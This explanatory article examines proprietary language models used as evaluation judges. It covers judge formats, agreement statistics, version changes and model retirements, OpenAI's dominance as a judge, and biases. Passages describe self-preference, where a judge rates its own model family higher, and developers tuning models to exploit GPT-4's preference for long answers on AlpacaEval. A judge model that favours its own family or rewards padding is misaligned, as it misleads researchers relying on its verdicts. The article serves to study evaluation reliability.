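# Proprietary AI models as evaluators: concentrated evaluative power and the cost of judging by API

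## What judge models do and what their owners control

A judge model is a large language model (LLM) that people prompt to score, label or rank the outputs of other AI systems. This practice, called "LLM-as-a-judge", spread from 2023 onwards as a substitute for human raters, who are slow and expensive. Researchers now use judge models to compare chatbots, to test whether a new method beats an old one and to filter training data. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic own many of these judges and also sell models of the kind being compared. Such a company supplies both a competing product and the judge that ranks it, and it charges for each use of the judge. This raises the questions of how concentrated judging is among a few model owners and how judging without them would affect expense, labour and accuracy.

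### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A short program can check a multiple-choice letter, a number or code that has to pass a test. Most requests to a chatbot don't have such easily checked answers. "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue," for example, has thousands of good answers, and they need not share any wording.

Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "air scatters blue light more than red light", the false answer "air scatters red light more than blue light" contains all the same words, while a correct answer about the blue part of sunlight bouncing around the sky contains few of them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called such metrics ineffective for open-ended questions and proposed using OpenAI's GPT-4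 in place of human raters. GPT-4 matched human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as the humans matched each other. Newer metrics that use a small language model to compare texts do better than word counting, but according to *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), they still have trouble with qualities like helpfulness.

### The judge call

A judge call is one request to a judge model that returns one verdict or one set of scores. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, adopt a formal description from an earlier survey. With the letter J for the judge, it reads:

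$$(Y, E, F) = J(T, C, X, R)$$

T is the type of evaluation, C the criteria, X the item and R an optional reference answer. The model returns the verdict Y and, if the prompt asks for them, an explanation E and feedback F on how to improve the item. In practice, a program pastes the instruction, the criteria, the user's question and the answer into a template, sends the text to the model and extracts the verdict from the reply.

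Small changes to a judge's inputs can greatly change its verdicts. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, showing it the answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. For this reason, *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the whole configuration: the stored weights, the chat template, the scoring instructions, the settings for generating text, the program that reads the verdict, and the software that runs the model. Under this definition, changing any one of these produces a different judge.

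### Three formats, one answer

Suppose a chatbot is asked why the sky is blue and gives this reply, labelled answer A: "Sunlight is a mix of colours. Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue reaches your eyes from the whole sky." The verdicts in the table are invented, but they use the usual formats.

| Format | What the judge receives | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | The question and answer A | 82 out of 100 |
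| Pairwise comparison | The question, answer A and a rival answer B: "The sky is blue because it reflects the sea." | A is better |
| Rubric scoring | The question, answer A and three yes-or-no criteria: mentions that sunlight mixes colours; explains that air scatters blue more than red; avoids words a ten-year-old may not know | Yes, yes, no: 2 out of 3 |

Judge prompts are often short. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used a pointwise scoring prompt that lists helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and asks for a single whole number from 0 to 100. Its pairwise prompt includes the instruction "Compare two responses to the same user question and decide which is better." Neither prompt defines "better" in much detail, so the model has to supply most of the standard.

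Pairwise comparison detects differences that pointwise scores miss. *PersEvalBench* (2026) ran five judges on 403 pairs of responses in which only one response used the user's history appropriately. Pointwise scoring rated the better response higher in 63.0% of pairs and produced a tie in 35.9%. Pairwise comparison identified the better response in 89.0%.

That sharpness requires more calls. Judging ten answers pointwise takes ten calls, while judging every pair takes 45, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Using both orders helps because judges tend to favour one position. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of deliberately similar answers, its verdict stayed consistent after a swap only 65% of the time. Sorting the answers to save calls is not safe either, because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the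 Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out.

Rubrics break the decision into smaller ones and leave less to the judge's general impression, but they do not remove its biases. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa et al., 2026) found that when a rubric lists several possible scores, models tend to pick scores at particular positions in the list.

### Checking a judge against people

The simplest check is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge and a human give the same verdict. A poor judge can score well on it. For example, a human and a judge might each prefer answer A in 80 of 100 pairs, with both choosing A in 70 pairs and both choosing B in 10. Their agreement is 80%, but a program that always printed "A" would also agree with this human 80% of the time.

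Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is 0.80. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance level, which is the score of the program that always prints "A".

Correcting for chance agreement makes a large difference in practice. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn chat questions, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, since the 85% figure excludes items on which humans saw no winner. The paper also found two judges that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly while strongly favouring answers in one position, so consistency alone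 does not show that a judge is good.

When the result is a ranking, researchers use rank correlation to compare the judge with humans. Suppose humans rank four chatbots W, X, Y, Z and the judge ranks them X, W, Y, Z. Five of the six pairs are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

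Neither tau nor ordinary correlation would change if the judge took twenty points off every chatbot's score. Judges with similar correlations can therefore differ widely in harshness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had twelve judges score practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school examination marked out of 1,000. Their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and the most lenient judge were 219 points apart. That gap may not matter for a leaderboard, but it does when essays have to reach a pass mark.

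All these measures also take the human labels as given. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three studies that used the summarisation benchmark SummEval and found that only one gave its judge the definition of fluency the human raters had used.

### Proprietary and open-weight judges

A proprietary judge is one whose owner does not release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Users reach it only through the owner's service, usually an API, the paid interface through which programs send text and receive replies. Anyone with the hardware can download, store and run an open-weight judge. A company can offer both kinds of model. OpenAI sells access to its GPT models and has also released the weights of GPT-oss 120B, one of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested.

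Someone who downloads a judge model can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and use it to prove years later that the judge is the same. When a model runs on someone else's server, its name is only a declaration by the service, as Usami and colleagues put it. This is also true of an open-weight model rented from a hosting company.

Users can request a model by the name of a snapshot, which is a fixed version such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or by an alias, which the owner can switch to a different model. Google switches the model behind its "latest" aliases with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists changes to the model behind the alias chat-latest in June, August and October 2026. A careful study that uses an alias therefore has to record which model it referred to at the time. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*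 (2026) did this, reporting that gemini-flash-latest referred to Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026.

A model name without a date may refer to a fixed snapshot rather than an alias. Anthropic has used dateless names for fixed snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation, according to its *Model IDs and versioning* page. Anthropic also warns there that changes to the software around a model can cause minor differences in behaviour even though the weights stay the same.

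Larger differences may also occur. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) found a strong effect in eight runs with a dated GPT-4o snapshot in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. The paper attributes the difference to a silent model update. This is a single case, and nobody without access to the weights can tell whether the model or the software around it changed.

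### Five things an owner can affect

Evaluative power is the ability to determine, directly or through one's model, which AI outputs and systems count as good. For the owner of a proprietary judge, it consists of control over the standard built into the model and over the model's version, availability, price and terms of use.

A judge model's standard comes from how its developer trained it. Users can write criteria into the prompt, but models often interpret those criteria in their own way and confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance, according to research that Chehbouni and colleagues review. An open-weight judge also comes with its developer's standard, but others can inspect and retrain the model.

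Whoever controls the model version decides when that standard changes. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave the same conference submissions to an earlier and a later version of two proprietary judges. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points with Claude Opus and by 53 with Gemini, while repeat runs moved at most five papers. Newer versions can also be more lenient. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of three open-weight judges, and two became more lenient on average. One of those, Mistral-Small 3.2, gave 93% of research proposals the same score, and 59% of the top-30% selection changed. Versions of open-weight judges are therefore not interchangeable either, but users can keep the old one.

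Researchers can use a proprietary judge only until its owner withdraws the model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. On 14 October 2026, it gave notice that its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down on 14 January 2027. Anthropic publishes retirement dates but can revise them until the model is retired. A withdrawal can also interrupt a study. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

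Owners charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually part of a word, and charge more for the reply than for the text sent. At OpenAI's September 2026 rates for GPT-6.1 Sol, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a judge call that sends 1,000 tokens and receives 100 costs 0.3 cents. In April 2026, rates for the 21 judges in the study by Norman and colleagues ranged from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. Recent price changes have often favoured users. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July 2026. The next month it also lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but guaranteed that promotional price only until 21 November.

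Terms of use, taken broadly, cover who may use a model and with which settings. OpenAI offers its biology model GPT-6 Rosalind only to approved organisations, for internal research. Its general model GPT-6 Astra is more widely available, but users cannot see the probabilities behind each word or set the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Norman and colleagues ran all their judges at temperature 0 to limit random variation, a setting GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Word probabilities can show how close a verdict was.

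### Influence and deliberate power

An owner can have a great deal of influence over evaluation without intending to. If many researchers choose the same judge because it is accurate, cheap or familiar, its standard spreads, and so does its self-preference, the tendency to score its own or its family's outputs higher than their quality warrants. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that this bias shifts scores on HealthBench, a medical chat benchmark, by up to 10 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4 points relative to a group of judges. The bias also appeared with criteria that a program can verify, so precise wording does not prevent it.

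An owner could use its power deliberately by tuning its judge to favour its own products or by refusing a rival's evaluators access. Retirements and price changes are deliberate too, but they are decisions about a product line, and the damage to a benchmark may be a side effect. Most of the evidence concerns influence through users' choices. Studies of bias and version changes measure what a judge does and cannot establish why its owner built it that way. Companies do have a motive to tilt evaluations, and Chehbouni and colleagues cite work showing that developers could selectively disclose their results on Chatbot Arena. But human voters do the judging on that leaderboard, so this is evidence of an incentive to game rankings, not of the misuse of a judge model.

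## Which models judge in published research

The influence a model owner gains from researchers' choices depends on how many researchers use judge models and whose models they pick. Large surveys of published papers now measure how common judge models are, but the evidence on who owns them comes from smaller reviews of particular fields.

### How common judge models have become

The largest count is in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), a study of natural language generation, the production of text by machines. The team collected 14,171 papers from four computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2025. Three open-weight language models read each paper and answered four yes-or-no questions: whether it dealt with text generation, and whether its authors evaluated the text with automatic metrics, judge models or people. The team took the majority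 answer, and a fourth model checked the answers for papers on text generation. The reading cost about $50 in model fees. The team then set aside tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the output, and analysed the 3,334 papers on the 30 most common remaining tasks.

In those papers, judge use rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Automatic metrics such as BLEU stayed at about 95%, so researchers have mostly added judge models to the older metrics rather than replacing them. Researchers in dialogue, summarisation and question answering took up judges quickly from 2023, but those in machine translation hardly used them until 2025.

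Eleven researchers annotated 110 papers by hand to test the extraction. Their answers on judge use matched the final model answers in 95% of cases, and nearly all the models' errors were false positives. About 16% of the papers that the models marked as using a judge did not use one, and about 25% of those marked as using human evaluation had none. Narrowing the sample to 30 tasks removed some of these errors. The shares of papers counted as using each method are probably still a little high, but the error is larger for human evaluation, so model judges most likely became more common than human evaluation in 2025.

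### Judges beside people or instead of them

Papers that use a judge model are more likely than others to report human evaluation, even though these trends suggest that judges are replacing human raters. In a regression by Yang and colleagues that adjusted for year, task and conference, papers with a judge were 1.28 times as likely to report human evaluation as papers without one (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.41). Papers from 2025 were 0.86 times as likely to report it as papers from 2020, though that interval reaches 1.00.

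Teams that evaluate thoroughly may use every method they can, and some need human ratings to check the judge. The regression cannot show what a team would have done if judges had not existed, so judges may still have replaced human evaluation in some areas. In question answering, for example, human evaluation dropped sharply as judge use grew.

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, studied 9,172 papers from 2023 to 2025, many of them from the same conferences. Their counts suggest another reason for the falling share, which is that the field grew faster than its use of human evaluation. Papers on long-form text generation that included human evaluation increased from 446 in 2023 to 872 in 2025, but all papers on long-form generation increased from 731 to 2,018, so the share with human evaluation fell from 61% to 43%. These counts are approximate, because Mei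 and colleagues used votes from three proprietary models to decide which papers qualified, and 72 of the 356 papers they then sampled and read by hand did not qualify.

Of the 679 papers with a judge in the survey by Yang and colleagues, 433 also included human evaluation, but only 254 (37% of the 679) explicitly validated the judge against it. The other 179 used both without comparing them, although in 76% of these, people and the judge rated at least one of the same qualities, so a comparison was usually possible. Some papers may have relied on earlier validation of the same judge, which this count would miss.

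Among the comparisons in 70 papers that the team annotated by hand, judges' scores correlated moderately well with people's on overall quality, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower.

It is also unclear whether validation is becoming more common. Mei and colleagues describe human checks of judges as increasing, but at EMNLP, one of the largest conferences in their study, the share of papers in which people and judges rated the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. The human ratings in such a check can be weak too. Among the papers Mei and colleagues read by hand that reported using more than one human rater, only about half reported how well the raters agreed.

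### Whose models they are

The review with the most detail on who owns the judge models is *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026). Doğruöz and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, as it stood on 14 November 2025. Their search terms for LLM judges matched the titles or abstracts of 650 papers. Of these, 49 also matched terms for multilingual work or for low-resource languages, which have little labelled text for training models. After reading the 49, they kept 33 in which a language model evaluated outputs.

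GPT-family models judged in 26 of the 33 papers and were the sole judge in ten. In the paper-by-paper list, every paper with a proprietary judge used one of OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini and Claude appeared only alongside GPT, as did Llama in ten of its 13 papers. Thirteen papers used only proprietary judges, while seven used none. Of those seven, three used only general-purpose open-weight models, and four relied on models specialised for judging or for medicine, such as JudgeLM and MedGemma.

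Two reviews of healthcare research provide further counts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (the MedJUDGE review, 2026) covers 49 studies. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 134, with a search that runs to February 2026.

| Review | Papers | With an OpenAI judge | With OpenAI as the only judge family |
|---|---|---|---|
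| Doğruöz and colleagues | 33, multilingual | 26 (79%) | 10 (30%) |
| MedJUDGE review | 49, healthcare | 36 (73%) | 27 (55%) |
| Li and colleagues | 134, healthcare | 90 (67%) | Not reported |

The reviews in the table cover different fields, and the two healthcare samples may overlap, so the falling percentages don't show a trend. OpenAI is well ahead in every review. In the largest sample, Google follows with 35 studies, Anthropic with 27, Meta with 25 and Alibaba with 24. Many studies use several model families, so the counts, including OpenAI's, add up to more than 134.

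In the healthcare review by Li and colleagues, half of the studies from January and February 2026 (22 of 44) used at least one open-weight judge, up from 43% (37 of 86) before 2026. The paper's text gives the 2026 figure as 40%, but its counts give 50%. The share of studies that used only open-weight judges stayed at about 20%, so the growth came from studies that used an open-weight judge alongside a proprietary one. Using both makes a result easier to cross-check, but the study still depends on the owner of the proprietary model. Healthcare may also be unusually favourable to open-weight judges, because hospitals often cannot send patient records to an outside API.

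The multilingual sample is so small that a single paper shifts a share by three percentage points, and the search missed papers that mention their judge only in the main text. The sample ends in November 2025, so it reflects choices made when GPT-4 and GPT-4o were the usual options, and researchers may choose differently now. The reviews also do not show how AI companies judge their own models before release or how businesses monitor their chatbots. This private use could be larger than the academic use and could favour models from different owners.

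### Missing checks in low-resource languages

A judge's verdicts are hardest to trust in languages that the model handles poorly. Of the 33 papers that Doğruöz and colleagues examined, 23 compared the judge with human ratings or reference labels in at least one language, two tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight did not test it at all.

Validation in one language may not carry over to another. One team in the sample built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a rated dataset already existed. Another team translated MT-Bench into Arabic and relied on GPT-4's agreement with people on the English original.

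Doğruöz and colleagues conclude that researchers still validate judges mostly in English. Their own list of papers supports a milder claim. Of the 23 papers with a human or reference check, 15 covered all their languages, three covered some, two covered only English and three did not specify. The eight papers with no check are stronger evidence of a problem, especially the three that judged text in low-resource languages:

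- For Nepali, Duwal and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only judge of generated text. They did not compare its verdicts with human ones and instead cited earlier work on how well leading models handle many languages.
- For Yorùbá, a West African language, Okewunmi and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score answers to questions. Three owners make a study less dependent on any one of them, but no human checked whether the three judges were right.
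- Thakur and colleagues compared systems in 18 languages, including Yorùbá, Swahili and Telugu, and treated GPT-4o's preferences as correct. They then trained a cheaper program to imitate those preferences. Its rankings matched GPT-4o's closely, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.909, but this only shows that it copied the judge well. Any errors GPT-4o made in Yorùbá could pass into the cheaper program.

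Other papers in the sample give reason to doubt such verdicts. Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human raters in ten Indian languages, using Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa that allows for more than two raters. Average agreement was 0.49 when the judge compared two answers and 0.31 when it scored a single answer. Agreement was especially poor for Bengali and Odia. Fu and Liu gave several judges the same content in 25 languages and found an average kappa of only about 0.3 between verdicts in different languages. Hada and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did when the people disagreed with each other, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. A judge that scores too generously can make a chatbot look ready for speakers it serves badly.

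Qualified raters are scarce in these languages, which makes a judge model attractive but also hard to check. Medicine has a similar problem, because many checks need clinicians. The model's owner has the most influence in such cases, because there is no competing human standard to check its verdicts against. None of the 33 papers includes an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

### Who makes the benchmarks

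Evaluative power comes from benchmarks as well as judge models, because whoever writes a popular benchmark decides which abilities count and often which judge to use. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) used a catalogue of 418 models and a registry of 248 benchmarks to test whether influence over benchmarks is concentrated even as the number of model makers grows.

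The number of model makers certainly grew. No more than two new ones appeared in any year before 2021, but 95 appeared in 2023 alone, and the total passed 150 in 2024. To measure influence over benchmarks, Cebrian and colleagues gave each benchmark b a weight:

$$a_b = \log(1 + c_b) + 0.25\,\log(1 + s_b)$$

Here $c_b$ is the number of citations and $s_b$ the number of stars, or user bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The logarithms keep a few very famous benchmarks from dominating the totals. The researchers divided each weight equally among the institutions behind the benchmark, then totaled each institution's shares. By this measure, the top institution held 31% of all influence and the top three held nearly half. By comparison, the most prolific model maker produced about 17% of the models.

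That comparison is shaky because the paper's figures for influence over benchmarks cannot all describe the same distribution. The paper also reports a Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares, which equals 1 when one institution holds everything. A single share of 31% would contribute 0.096, yet the paper gives the whole index as 0.042 in one place and 0.020 in another. An index of 0.020 would limit the largest share to about 14%, below the 17% for model making. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, appears as 0.89 in the text and 0.675 in a table. Influence over benchmarks is clearly uneven, but the paper does not securely establish that it is more concentrated than model making.

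The study also did not find that concentration was increasing. It estimated that concentration fell for both benchmarks and models, but neither trend is statistically distinguishable from no change. The institutional data are uncertain because Cebrian and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash infer each author's affiliation from their name and the paper's title and year.

Google has the most connections of any institution in the study's network of benchmarks, authors and institutions, while OpenAI ranks tenth. OpenAI's prominence in evaluation therefore seems to come much more from other people using its models as judges than from creating benchmarks itself.

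Cebrian and colleagues also simulated how concentration arises. At each step, a new evaluator either publishes a benchmark or picks an existing one, favouring popular benchmarks but avoiding overused ones. When almost nobody published new benchmarks, one came to dominate, however strongly evaluators avoided overused tests. Even a small flow of new benchmarks broke that dominance. However, the simulation does not include judge models, and new benchmarks might not reduce concentration among those. If the new benchmarks all use GPT-4 as their judge, OpenAI keeps its influence over the verdicts even as more people influence the questions.

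## GPT-4 as referee of chatbot benchmarks

University researchers, not OpenAI, built the benchmarks that made OpenAI's models the usual judges: MT-Bench and AlpacaEval in 2023 and Arena-Hard in 2024. All three used a version of GPT-4 as their default judge and ranked OpenAI's chatbots against those of its competitors.

### What each benchmark asks of GPT-4

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, roleplay and maths, and each question has a follow-up. In one example, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 scores each reply out of 10, and a chatbot's result is the average of its 160 scores.

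AlpacaEval began as a tool for developing Alpaca, a chatbot from Stanford, and grew into a public leaderboard of more than 120 models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo, a later GPT-4 model, is both the judge and the opponent. For each of 805 instructions, the judge receives one answer from the tested model and one from GPT-4 Turbo, and returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, which is 50% by definition for GPT-4 Turbo itself.

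Arena-Hard uses OpenAI's models at more stages. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo rated the prompts on seven qualities, such as specificity and domain knowledge, and the researchers sampled 500 from highly rated topics. To test a chatbot, GPT-4 Turbo writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the chatbot's answer with one from an older GPT-4 on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, once in each order, so a test takes 1,000 verdicts and costs about $20.

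### The evidence for choosing GPT-4

The figure of over 80% agreement between GPT-4 and people comes from about 3,000 votes that Zheng and colleagues collected from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. On the first question of each pair, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and any verdict that flipped when the answers were swapped. With both included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, so GPT-4 still agrees with a person at least as often as a second person does.

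Agreement also depended on the gap in quality between the two chatbots, ranging from about 70% when they were well matched to close to 100% when one was much better. The models at the top of a leaderboard are usually well matched, so the judge's preferences matter most for the places companies compete hardest to win.

GPT-4's verdicts could also change people's minds. When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some had probably missed an error that GPT-4 caught, though a fluent explanation may also persuade people when it is wrong.

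The alternatives at the time were mostly worse. To test how easily padding fools a judge, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, GPT-4 in 9%. A year later, Li and colleagues ran Arena-Hard with four judges and compared each judge's ranking of 20 models with Chatbot Arena's. The rank correlation was 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 for Llama 3 70B. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.95, but it scored below GPT-4 Turbo on a stricter measure that counts only confident differences between models. By 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was a defensible choice of judge but no longer the only one.

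### The biases its advocates reported

The researchers who promoted GPT-4 as a judge also published its faults. Besides the sensitivity to answer order, the most damaging was its preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval's creators had not controlled for length because human raters also liked longer answers, but once the benchmark became a leaderboard, developers could exploit the preference. Dubois and colleagues showed how easy this was by changing GPT-4 Turbo's instructions. Its win rate against its default answers was 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

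Their remedy was a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from three things: the models, the difference in length and the instruction. The probability that model m beats the baseline b on instruction x is

$$P = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta L}{\operatorname{sd}(\Delta L)} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's general strength, $\Delta L$ the difference in length, $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of the instruction and $\psi$ the effect of that difficulty on each model. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability. After fitting the formula to real verdicts, the researchers recalculated every win rate with $\Delta L$ set to zero, as if the answers had been equally long. GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank to 41.9–51.6%, and the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

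This kind of correction works for a bias that someone can measure. Self-preference is harder to correct because nobody has a simple measure of how much an answer resembles the judge's own writing. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers left open whether the models favour their own answers. On Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher than people did and Claude models lower.

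### The conflict-of-interest argument

The case against judging with a competitor's model is that the judge's owner competes in the ranking, its model supplies the standard that decides the ranking, and developers of other models then tune their products towards that standard. If all of this is true, the owner benefits without tampering with anything.

That the owner competes is plain fact. On AlpacaEval, every contestant plays against an OpenAI model before an OpenAI judge.

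The model supplies the standard, but only within limits. Chatbot Arena acted as an outside check, because researchers would have had little reason to adopt a judge whose rankings differed greatly from Arena's. But the differences between the four judges' results on Arena-Hard show how much a ranking can depend on the judge, even when the questions, answers and instructions stay the same.

There is good evidence that developers tune towards these benchmarks. Researchers who invent training methods use them to decide which methods work. For example, *RainbowPO* (2024), which combines several techniques for training models on preferences, uses AlpacaEval's default judging template. When Dubois and colleagues removed the effect of answer length, open models that had gone through preference training lost the most places. They consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's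 bias towards long answers.

Tuning can raise a benchmark score a great deal without improving other abilities much. Zheng and colleagues report that training a small LLaMA model on only 3,000 selected conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. They explain the gain by suggesting that such data teaches "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)". But the original LLaMA had not been trained for conversation, so much of the gain was probably a real improvement for users.

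Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, ran a more controlled test. They trained three copies of the same model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% of data from Chatbot Arena, then had GPT-4o compare each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard prompts. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. MMLU scores did not improve; they were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. This shows that a developer can gain a lot by preparing for one benchmark. But the experiment can't separate practice on similar questions from adaptation to the judge's preferences, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test, would miss some real improvements in conversation.

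Tuning models to the judge does not necessarily help the judge's owner climb the ranking, though. GPT-4's bias toward longer answers hurt OpenAI's older models, which gave shorter ones. With length control, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places, compared with five for Claude 3 Opus. Rivals who learn which answers the judge scores highly can overtake the owner's products. The owner still gains, because competitors' models increasingly behave in ways that its judge scores highly.

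### Favouritism, self-preference and merit

A judge may rank its owner's model first because the owner rigged the judge, because the judge has an unintended bias toward text like its own, or because that model is the best.

Merit explains a good part of GPT-4's early success. On MMLU, which needs no judge, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, GPT-3.5 70.0% and the best open model in the MT-Bench study 52.1%. A good judge would therefore have preferred GPT-4, so a high score from a judge in its own model family is weak evidence of bias. A better measure of bias is how far that score exceeds the one from human raters or unrelated judges.

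GPT-4's verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish self-preference from deliberate favouritism, but the early history gives little support to favouritism. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three months before Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, so it could not have tuned the original model for that benchmark. A company rigging its judge would also be unlikely to choose a bias that lowered its own older models' rankings on AlpacaEval. Neither point rules out tampering with later versions.

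A judge that overrates its own family's models may not be showing self-preference in a strict sense. If it favours bulleted lists and those models use many lists, it will overrate them, along with every other model that writes lists. That would fit Zheng and colleagues' finding that judges also favoured some unrelated models.

### Swapping the judge

Researchers can measure the excess by having a judge from another model family rescore the same answers. Studies from 2026 that did this got very different results.

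*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot acts on needs that the user has only implied. In one conversation, a user planning an art installation signs off by saying they will load the car after work. The chatbot passes if it offers a packing list based on earlier details and fails if it just wishes them luck. GPT-5.4 writes the criteria before the chatbot replies, then judges the reply as a pass, a partial pass worth half a point, or a fail. Because GPT-5.5, also made by OpenAI, ranked first, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 judge the same replies from seven models in 50 of the conversations.

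| Model under test | Score from GPT-5.4 | Score from Claude Opus 4.7 | Score from Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |
| Average of all seven models | 57.5 | 57.4 | 58.4 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first only when the judge is from its own family. The other two judges both rank Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, first, and Kimi K2.6 ranks GPT-5.5 third. The averages in the last row are almost equal, so the judges did not differ much in overall harshness. Yet each judge scored its own family's model higher than the other two judges did. If family made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 27 times. This looks like self-preference in all three families, not just OpenAI's.

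The evidence is only suggestive, because each score has a margin of error of six or seven points and the intervals for the leading models overlap. GPT-5.5 also came first under all three judges in the hardest category, in which the user has already said that the task is finished. Its lead over the runner-up was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as judge, 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi. If the other judges are closer to the truth, a researcher who relied on GPT-5.4 alone would have named the right winner but exaggerated its lead at least threefold.

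Even the smaller margins may partly reflect family influence, because Claude and Kimi applied criteria that GPT-5.4 had written. Human ratings could help show which judge was right, but Harfi and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's verdicts with a human majority on only 45 replies, seven of them from GPT-5.5.

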